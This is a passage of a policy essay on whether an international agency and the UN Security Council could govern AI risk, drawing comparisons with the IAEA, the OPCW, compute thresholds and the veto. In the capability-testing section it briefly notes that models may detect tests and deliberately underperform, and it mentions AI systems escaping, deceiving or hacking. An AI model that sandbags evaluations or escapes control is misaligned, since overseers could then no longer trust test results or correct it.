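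Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. At the Board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador answered that they were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV.

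Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors did not end with the bombing, but its worry about what they might reveal to an attacker is reasonable. In June the same four governments had praised the IAEA's "professional, independent, and impartial work" (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)), but that is unlikely to reassure Iran when one of them has bombed the sites. An AI agency could face a similar problem, because an attacker could use an international register of the largest data centres as a list of targets.

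### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

For several years, the OPCW's investigators in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN team named culprits until late 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. Britain then asked for a special session of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members, who voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators in Syria.

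Russia argued that the vote rewrote the convention without an amendment and gave the organization work that belonged to the Security Council. Supporters replied that checking compliance had always been the organization's job, and that naming a culprit is a finding of fact rather than a punishment. The supporters had the better legal argument, since the new team cannot convict or sanction anyone. But the organization gained an important power by majority vote, over the objections of Russia, the main suspect's closest ally. A minimal world organization would have to ask whether such a vote interprets its mandate or expands it.

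In 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. It later blamed the government for the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, and the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015. Its findings against both sides of the war are some evidence of impartiality.

The team names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" it has the right one, though a criminal court would require more. Chemistry can't determine which standard is right. With a stricter standard, the team might have named nobody, while a looser one would have made false accusations more likely.

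### What an AI agency would measure

Proposals for an AI agency combine several tasks, which need very different kinds of evidence.

| Task | What the agency would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into a protected network | Testers may miss an ability that a better method would reveal |
| Licensing | Whether a developer has enough evidence that a system is safe | Somebody has to decide what is enough |
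| Limits on computing | How many operations a training run uses, or how many chips a site has | The relation between computing and danger keeps changing |
| Incident reporting | How often systems escape, attack outsiders or deceive people | Developers may not notice or admit an incident |
| Verification of agreements | Whether governments and companies keep specific promises | The proof may expose commercial or military secrets |

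Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a computing threshold, along with their developers' security and management. The network could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Other researchers want an international body to certify national regulators instead of inspecting every company itself. This would be less intrusive but would depend on the regulators' honesty.

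Capability tests seem the closest equivalent to weighing uranium, but their results are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Failing is also less reassuring than it used to be, because models may detect that they are being tested and deliberately underperform. AISI has said that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

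Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests some simpler measures of what happens inside companies: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. An agency could collect these figures from every developer, but it would need staff inside the companies to check them, and a government might regard those people as foreign spies. AI companies also have at least as much proprietary information to protect as drug companies do, and Wasil and colleagues note that concerns about such information led the United States to reject a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons.

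### Uranium and model weights

A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place at a time. Enriching it for a bomb takes special equipment and leaves tiny particles that inspectors can find years later by wiping a wall with a cloth. Iran and the IAEA also mean the same thing by 60 percent enrichment.

A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original untouched, and an inspector checking the inventory would find nothing missing. A company that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove it had destroyed every copy. The model's abilities also depend on the tools, instructions and time it has, so somebody may find a way to make an old model much more capable without retraining it.

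Chips are probably the best thing to count. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who describe computing as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Few companies can make advanced chips, and large data centres use a lot of electricity. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or recommending films. The IAEA has a similar problem at Isfahan, where in early 2026 its analysts saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex that had held enriched uranium, but could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

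The IAEA lost access to the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges in February 2021 and can no longer say how many Iran has. This suggests that governments would have to keep a register of chips going without long gaps. They would also have to start it before large numbers of chips had disappeared into private hands, and it is already late for that.

### The trouble with 10^26

Many rules use training computation to decide which models need attention. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, or 1 followed by 25 zeros. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used 10^26, and California's current law uses the same figure.

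A rough calculation shows why regulators liked such a high number. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. To reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 of these chips, which would draw roughly 40 megawatts with their cooling and be difficult to hide. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 2,900 chips, and one of 10^24 would need 290, which could fit in a large room. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would now need fewer of them.

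A threshold of 10^26 training operations may miss very capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect his own company more than most.

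On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking computing use. Another user replied that "most" Claude models need not include the largest ones. That correction is fair, but a threshold that covers only the largest models will still miss others that are nearly as capable.

Lowering the line has drawbacks too. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a line of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. He puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026), more than ten times Kaplan's figure for most of Anthropic's models. Outsiders can't easily check either figure because companies usually keep their training computation secret.

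A lower line would also go out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to one third every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore keep such models covered for a little over two years, or about 15 months if the computing needed fell to one sixth every year. Each time the line was lowered, inspectors would have more and smaller sites to watch.

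Even counting the computing used for an AI model involves choices. Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement over whether the total should include only the main training run or also later training and use. If later training is left out, a developer could do more of the work at that stage. Another developer could download an open-weight model and add dangerous skills with a small fraction of the computing originally used to train it.

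OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Loss is more informative than a count of operations because it reflects better methods as well as more computing. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage, when they are trained to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore be very unequal in danger.

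A regulator could instead judge the danger directly. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which officials would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This test addresses the harm people fear, but it requires a forecast. Inspectors from rival countries could agree on a chip count and still disagree widely about how many people a model might kill. Rules that follow the danger more closely leave more room for an official's opinion, or for a government to pressure that official.

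### How much evidence is enough?

Better science would narrow those disagreements but could not remove every value judgement from the agency's findings. The American philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in a 1953 article, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

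Suppose testers estimate a probability *p* that a model is dangerous. Wrongly calling it dangerous does harm *F*, and wrongly calling it safe does harm *M*. Calling the model dangerous has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

An official who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should sound the alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent. One who thinks it is 9 times as bad should wait until the probability exceeds 10 percent. If testers estimate the probability at 5 percent, the two officials will issue opposite findings from the same evidence without either making a scientific error.

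Heather Douglas, another philosopher, showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the same problem comes up long before the final conclusion. In one example, pathologists looked at slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Before officials see any totals, a pathologist has to decide how to count the borderline slides. Counting them as cancer makes the study less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to classify a harmless dose as dangerous.

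AI testers make many choices of this kind, such as how long to keep trying before they conclude that a model can't do something, and whether an attack counts as a success if the model needed one hint. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and left its simulated network undefended, which makes sense if missing a dangerous ability is the worse mistake. A developer who faced a ban because of the result would have reason to prefer a test with the safeguards on.

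### Can the agency leave the values to others?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to somebody else. On this view, an AI agency might report a 5 percent chance that a model was dangerous, and governments would decide whether that was too high.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 5 percent, a scientist has to accept that 5 percent is the right figure, which again means deciding that the evidence is good enough. The German philosopher Gregor Betz has suggested that scientists avoid this by hedging until nobody could reasonably dispute what they say. An agency could report that the probability was between 1 and 20 percent, which would be more honest than a falsely exact figure. But when the science is weak, the undisputed range may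 be so wide that it hardly helps governments, and they will ask the experts what they think.

Douglas accepts that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but holds that they must not count as evidence themselves. A tester who fears a pandemic may therefore ask for strong proof that a biology model is safe, but must not record a failed attempt as a success. This rule is useful to an agency because an outside reviewer can often check whether the staff have followed it.

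Separating assessment from decision also helps, even if the separation is never complete. The UN's scientific panel on AI, for example, may not recommend policies. At the IAEA, staff write the reports and the Board votes, so a government can accept the inspectors' measurements while opposing a resolution based on them. In 2003 this separation let ElBaradei contradict Washington without having to take a position on the war. It helped Grossi less in 2025, when Iran treated the report, the vote and the bombs as parts of a single campaign.

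An agency can still treat countries impartially even if its standards involve value judgments. Setting the IAEA's significant quantity, for example, means deciding how much risk of a missed bomb to tolerate, and critics have argued for years that a skilled designer could make a bomb with much less than 25 kilograms. But the figure is the same for Japan and Iran, and inspectors can't adjust it to catch a country they dislike. Governments could agree on similar conventions for AI, such as the number of attempts in a test and how many false alarms to accept, before anyone knew which company's model would fail. American and Chinese testers could then examine the same model separately and publish any disagreement.

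The choice of governing board would test this impartiality early. If the agency reserved seats for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA does, the United States and China would help oversee the inspection of their own companies. Without them on the board, the agency would probably never get into the data centres. The World Internet Conference mentions China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Washington might see a body that began as a Chinese proposal much as Tehran sees the IAEA.

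A technical agency could most realistically stay impartial when counting chips and establishing the basic facts of an incident, because rival inspectors can check the same records. Impartiality is harder in capability tests, though agreed conventions and published disagreements would help. Licensing is the least suitable task for such an agency, because the acceptable level of risk is a political choice. Staff who refused a licence would be making that choice themselves, and a government whose leading company lost billions as a result could reasonably question their authority to make it.

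## Can a Council with five vetoes govern AI risk fairly?

If an agency's staff should not decide how much AI risk is acceptable, governments have to. The Security Council is the only place where a few governments can decide for all 193 UN members, and any one of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The United States and China, which lead in frontier AI, both have a veto.

### How the voting works

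Article 27 of the Charter gives each of the Council's fifteen members one vote. A procedural decision, such as whether to hold a meeting on AI, needs nine votes, and nobody can veto it. Every other decision also needs nine votes, but fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can abstain if it dislikes a draft but doesn't want to block it.

In the autumn of 2026, Security Council drafts failed both by veto and for lack of votes. On September 17, eleven members voted to keep a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China vetoed the draft (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). On October 30, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara and proposed its own, which would have extended the UN peacekeeping mission there for a year. The Russian draft got only three votes, so the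 United States did not need a veto to defeat it (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). The mission ended after 35 years.

The great powers would not have joined the UN without a veto. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) notes that the League of Nations, which the United States never joined, had let every member of its council block decisions. At the UN's founding conference in 1945, smaller states objected to giving the great powers a veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. The great powers also wanted to be able to stop any action that might involve their own troops. A minimal world organization has a further reason to accept the veto, because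 ordering force against a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war the organization exists to prevent.

By April 7, 2026, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Counting the votes on Iran and Western Sahara, the total is at least 323. Britain and France have not used the veto since 1989.

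No permanent member has vetoed a resolution on controlling AI, but this does not mean the five agree. Diplomats speak of a "pocket veto" when a government drops or weakens a draft because it expects a permanent member to block it. Such cases leave little written evidence, and Security Council Report suggests that a research institute start recording them.

### Who has a seat and who builds the AI

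Neither Africa nor Latin America has a permanent seat, and China is the only permanent member from Asia, where most people live. By UN population estimates, the five permanent members have about 2 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 25 percent. Without China, the share is 8 percent. The full Council of 2026, including its ten elected members, has only about 30 percent, since India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria are not on it.

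Africa has about 1.5 billion people and three of the ten elected seats. Amani Africa's *From Ezulwini to an Equitable World Order* notes that Africa's 54 states make up over a quarter of the UN's membership and that the continent features in 70 percent of the Council's agenda. These figures are only a rough guide to fairness, because a seat belongs to a government, and some governments represent their people much less than others do.

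Frontier AI is concentrated in even fewer countries than the Council's permanent seats. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organizations in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. In early 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. Among the other three veto holders, Britain hosts Google DeepMind, which an American company owns, France has a smaller developer, Mistral, and Russia has no leading developer.

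Some of the places that matter most to the supply of AI chips have little or no say in the Council's decisions. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and is not a UN member. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has no permanent seat.

### Effectiveness and legitimacy

The veto makes the Council less effective because it blocks action in the countries with the most capable AI systems. If the Council tried to halt a training run in California, the United States could veto the resolution, and China could do the same for a company in Hangzhou.

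A permanent member can also use its veto to protect its allies. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 58 draft resolutions vetoed between 2000 and September 2025. Of these, 19 concerned the Middle East, including the Palestinian question, and the United States vetoed 17 of them. Another 18 concerned Syria, and Russia vetoed them all. The US veto might therefore protect an American company's data centre in an allied Gulf state from Council action as well as it would protect one in Texas.

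One veto on their list involved a new military technology. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution reaffirming states' existing duty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials had said that Russia was developing such a weapon, which Russia denied. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft, arguing that it should have covered all weapons in space. If a permanent member will block the restatement of a rule it has already accepted, the Council is unlikely to adopt a new rule on AI whenever one of the five is suspected of doing what the rule would prohibit.

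The Council could still act against a dangerous AI project in a weak country with no powerful allies. This might prevent harm, but it would be the opposite of the non-selective enforcement that Habermas wanted.

The objection about legitimacy would remain even if the five permanent members agreed on everything. An escaped AI system could harm people in Lagos as easily as people in San Francisco, but Nigeria has no permanent seat on the Council. The Council's rules could also preserve the advantage of those already ahead in AI, as a permanent cap on new training would. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, warns that rules written mainly in rich countries may not reflect the needs or values of poorer ones, and that concentrated AI capabilities will deepen imbalances of power.

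Habermas had a related worry about hegemonic law, the rules a dominant power makes for others without feeling bound by them. After the invasion of Iraq, he wrote that he preferred an inclusive world organization, though "often weak and selective", to the decisions of a "well-meaning hegemon", even if the hegemon might get better results. A government can sincerely believe that its plan is good for everyone and still be wrong, because it has not had to listen to the people it affects. Habermas took from Kant the idea that laws between states take equal account of everyone's interests only if an inclusive procedure produces them.

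The Council only partly meets that standard. Unlike a hegemon, its members have to persuade one another, but five of them can exempt themselves from what the Council decides. How much this matters depends on the rule. A Council ban on using AI to make a plague would need little further consent, but a limit on computing would need much more.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once before to remove the veto for a dangerous new technology. On June 14, 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

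Under Baruch's plan, countries that broke the rules would be sure to face punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. The permanent members would have kept their vetoes on every other subject.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing that governments ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks first, and work out controls afterwards. He also refused to weaken the veto. The commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it had no power to impose the plan. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

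The Soviet government had reasons to refuse the plan besides the veto clause. Stalin had already ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb. The plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had its weapons, and the authority would probably have had a majority friendly to Washington. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would have been the only ones who knew how to build a bomb.

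Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American study behind the plan, thought the clause on punishment added nothing and would make the Soviets less likely to accept the plan. Punishing a great power meant war, whatever the voting rule. His criticism seems right, and it also applies to AI. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, a vote without a veto could put the violation on record and justify sanctions, but it would not make either country easy to coerce.

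The plan also shows that a remedy for the Council's ineffectiveness can look unfair. American officials thought removing the veto would ensure that nobody could cheat without punishment, but Soviet officials thought it would give a hostile majority power over them while their rival was ahead. Chinese officials could object similarly to an American proposal to freeze AI at today's level and punish violators. China is much closer behind than the Soviet Union was in 1946, so a freeze would leave it at less of a disadvantage, but it may also have more hope of catching up.

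### When the great powers did agree

The permanent members have sometimes acted together because they all feared the same thing. None of them wanted terrorists to get nuclear weapons, which made the 2004 resolution possible. Between 2006 and 2017, they also supported repeated rounds of sanctions on North Korea, whose nuclear tests alarmed China as well as the United States.

In these cases the restraint fell mainly on others, as it did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union promoted together during the Cold War.

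The permanent members have occasionally restrained themselves too. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They did so through a voluntary treaty rather than a Council order, after radioactive fallout had turned up in milk and children's teeth and frightened the public. The three governments gave up fairly little, since they could still test underground. France and China refused to join and went on testing in the air.

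An AI system that nobody could control might frighten governments as nuclear fallout did, because it could harm its makers first. But nobody can yet measure the danger from a future AI system as convincingly as scientists could measure fallout in milk. The permanent members are therefore more likely to agree to keep AI-assisted weapons from terrorists than to restrain their own companies.

Agreement based on a shared fear can also end when other quarrels become more important. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions on North Korea. In the debate after the September 2026 vote on the Iran panel, China's delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on American strikes, according to UN News' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). China and Russia may still oppose an Iranian bomb, but this was no longer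 enough to make them help the United States monitor Iran.

### Making interested members abstain

Article 27(3) of the Charter already limits the veto by requiring a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions about settling it peacefully. Suppose an American company's agent broke into Chinese government computers and China asked for an inquiry. Both governments would probably be parties to the dispute, so neither could vote, and nine of the other thirteen members could investigate or recommend a settlement.

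Members have largely ignored this rule. Security Council Report cites eight cases between 1946 and 1951 in which members obeyed it, and a scholar's count of sixteen between 1952 and 1990 in which they did not. Governments also disagree about what separates a "dispute" from a "situation" and who counts as a party. In 2024, world leaders called for full respect for the rule. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice to clarify it.

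Reviving the rule would make it easier to find out what had happened, and would need no new consent because every UN member accepted the rule by joining. But it does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, so the United States could still veto an order to shut the agent down.

A 2015 code of conduct commits the 130 states that support it not to vote against credible draft resolutions aimed at stopping genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and Britain have signed it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. The code could cover mass killing with an AI-designed pathogen, but it probably wouldn't cover an accidental loss of control.

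### Taking the matter to the General Assembly

Since April 2022, every veto has led to a debate in the General Assembly. Resolution 76/262 requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. The member that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to. Governments had used this procedure fifteen times by November 2026, according to *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe* (Moutawakil, 2026).

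A debate lets countries outside the Council be heard and makes the permanent members answer for their votes in public, but it does not undo the veto. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said at the debate on Iran that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action". Embarrassment would probably have little effect on the United States, which already openly opposes international control of AI. A pocket veto does not trigger a debate, because nobody has formally voted against anything.

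The Assembly can do more under a procedure called Uniting for Peace, which it created in 1950 when the Council was deadlocked over the Korean War. Nine members of the Council can refer a blocked matter to the Assembly, and because the referral is procedural, no member can veto it. The Assembly can also call an emergency session on its own. It may then recommend collective measures, including armed force in some cases, if two thirds of the members voting agree. Security Council Report counts eight referrals by the Council, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022.

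Recommendations don't bind anyone, but they can have practical effects. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe set one up. The Assembly also created a body in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, without using Uniting for Peace. Gaston (2026) argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could similarly preserve some of the work of the peacekeeping mission that ended in Western Sahara.

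The Assembly could ask countries to stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines to a reckless AI developer. This might work better than many Council resolutions if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea complied and Taiwan cooperated. The request would have broader support than a Council order, but governments that depended on the developer could ignore it.

Voting by country is not perfectly fair either. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. In theory, two thirds of the UN's members could pass a recommendation while representing less than a tenth of the world's population.

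### A larger Council

African governments want to change the Council itself. In 2005 the African Union agreed on a common position, the Ezulwini Consensus. The text, which the Global Policy Forum reproduces, demands at least two permanent seats for Africa with all existing privileges, including the veto, and a total of five elected seats. It opposes the veto in principle, but says that while the veto exists, new permanent members should have it "as a matter of common justice".

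The African Union would choose the countries to fill these seats. Its *Decision on the Reform of the United Nations Security Council* says these countries would act on its behalf. This would give them a stronger claim to represent a continent than France or Britain has. At a meeting in Nairobi in May 2026, the chair of the African Union's commission said Africa was "demanding the correction of a historical injustice" (African Union (2026)).

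In September 2024 the United States offered to support two permanent African seats without the veto. The Wilson Center's *Africa and the US “Non-Proposal” on UN Security Council Reform* argues that such proposals risk preserving an unequal order. India wants the veto extended, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for UNSC Reforms, Says Veto Power Must Extend to All* (2026).

A veto would let African members refuse an AI rule that kept their countries permanently behind, or demand a share of the benefits in return. A permanent seat without a veto would mostly give them a better chance to argue. But more vetoes would make it harder to pass anything. Suppose each permanent member had a 20 percent chance of blocking a given AI measure, independently of the others. With five vetoes, the chance that none of them blocked it would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With seven it would be 21 percent,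 and with eleven, if Brazil, Germany, India and Japan also joined, 9 percent. The real odds would be somewhat better because allies often vote together, but an enlarged Council would still pass fewer measures in exchange for broader consent.

Reforming the Council would require an amendment to the UN Charter. Two thirds of UN members would have to approve it, and two thirds, including all five permanent members, would have to ratify it. Governments have done this once, after the Assembly voted in 1963 to add four elected seats. Four of the five permanent members voted against the change or abstained, but all five ratified it within two years. The new seats did not weaken anyone's veto, and nobody has found a formula for new permanent seats that the five would accept.

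### A treaty outside the Council

Governments could instead write an AI treaty with its own voting rules and no veto. It would bind only the countries that joined, so it would rest on their consent much more than a Council order does. Governments could also negotiate safety rules and access to the technology in the same talks, which the Council is poorly suited to do.

The United States and China could stay out of the treaty. If it took effect without them, it would regulate everyone except the main developers, but if it waited for them, either could block it, just as with a Council veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has this problem. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Its monitoring stations work anyway, and have detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. An AI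 treaty could similarly start with shared monitoring and leave the harder obligations until the United States and China joined. But AI inspectors would usually need access to a data centre, whereas seismic stations can detect an explosion from outside the country.

### A deal between the two leaders

An agreement between the United States and China could do the most to reduce the danger directly, because it would restrain the countries with the most capable developers. They could go beyond their arrangement for reporting incidents and agree, for example, not to train certain systems until both sides could check the safeguards. Both countries could keep their vetoes, but a veto could not prevent one from ending its cooperation if the other violated the agreement.

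Such a deal might be hegemonic law, made by two powers for everyone else. They could agree to slow down together, or to keep the technology from third countries and share the market. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that other countries can win concessions if the two leaders need their signatures. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and countries without nuclear weapons then secured stronger promises on peaceful technology and future disarmament. The nuclear powers have been slow to keep the promise to disarm, so outsiders would need firmer promises in an AI agreement.

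The United States and China might instead take their deal to the Security Council and make it binding on all states. The deal would need nine votes, so any seven of the ten elected members could stop it by voting no or abstaining. Those members could demand an expiry date or better access to AI before agreeing. But elected members are vulnerable to pressure. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorizing force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and an American diplomat told its ambassador that it was the most expensive no vote he had ever cast. The United States soon cut off about $70 million in aid. Only Cuba had voted with Yemen. The United States and China would find it harder to punish seven governments that held out together.
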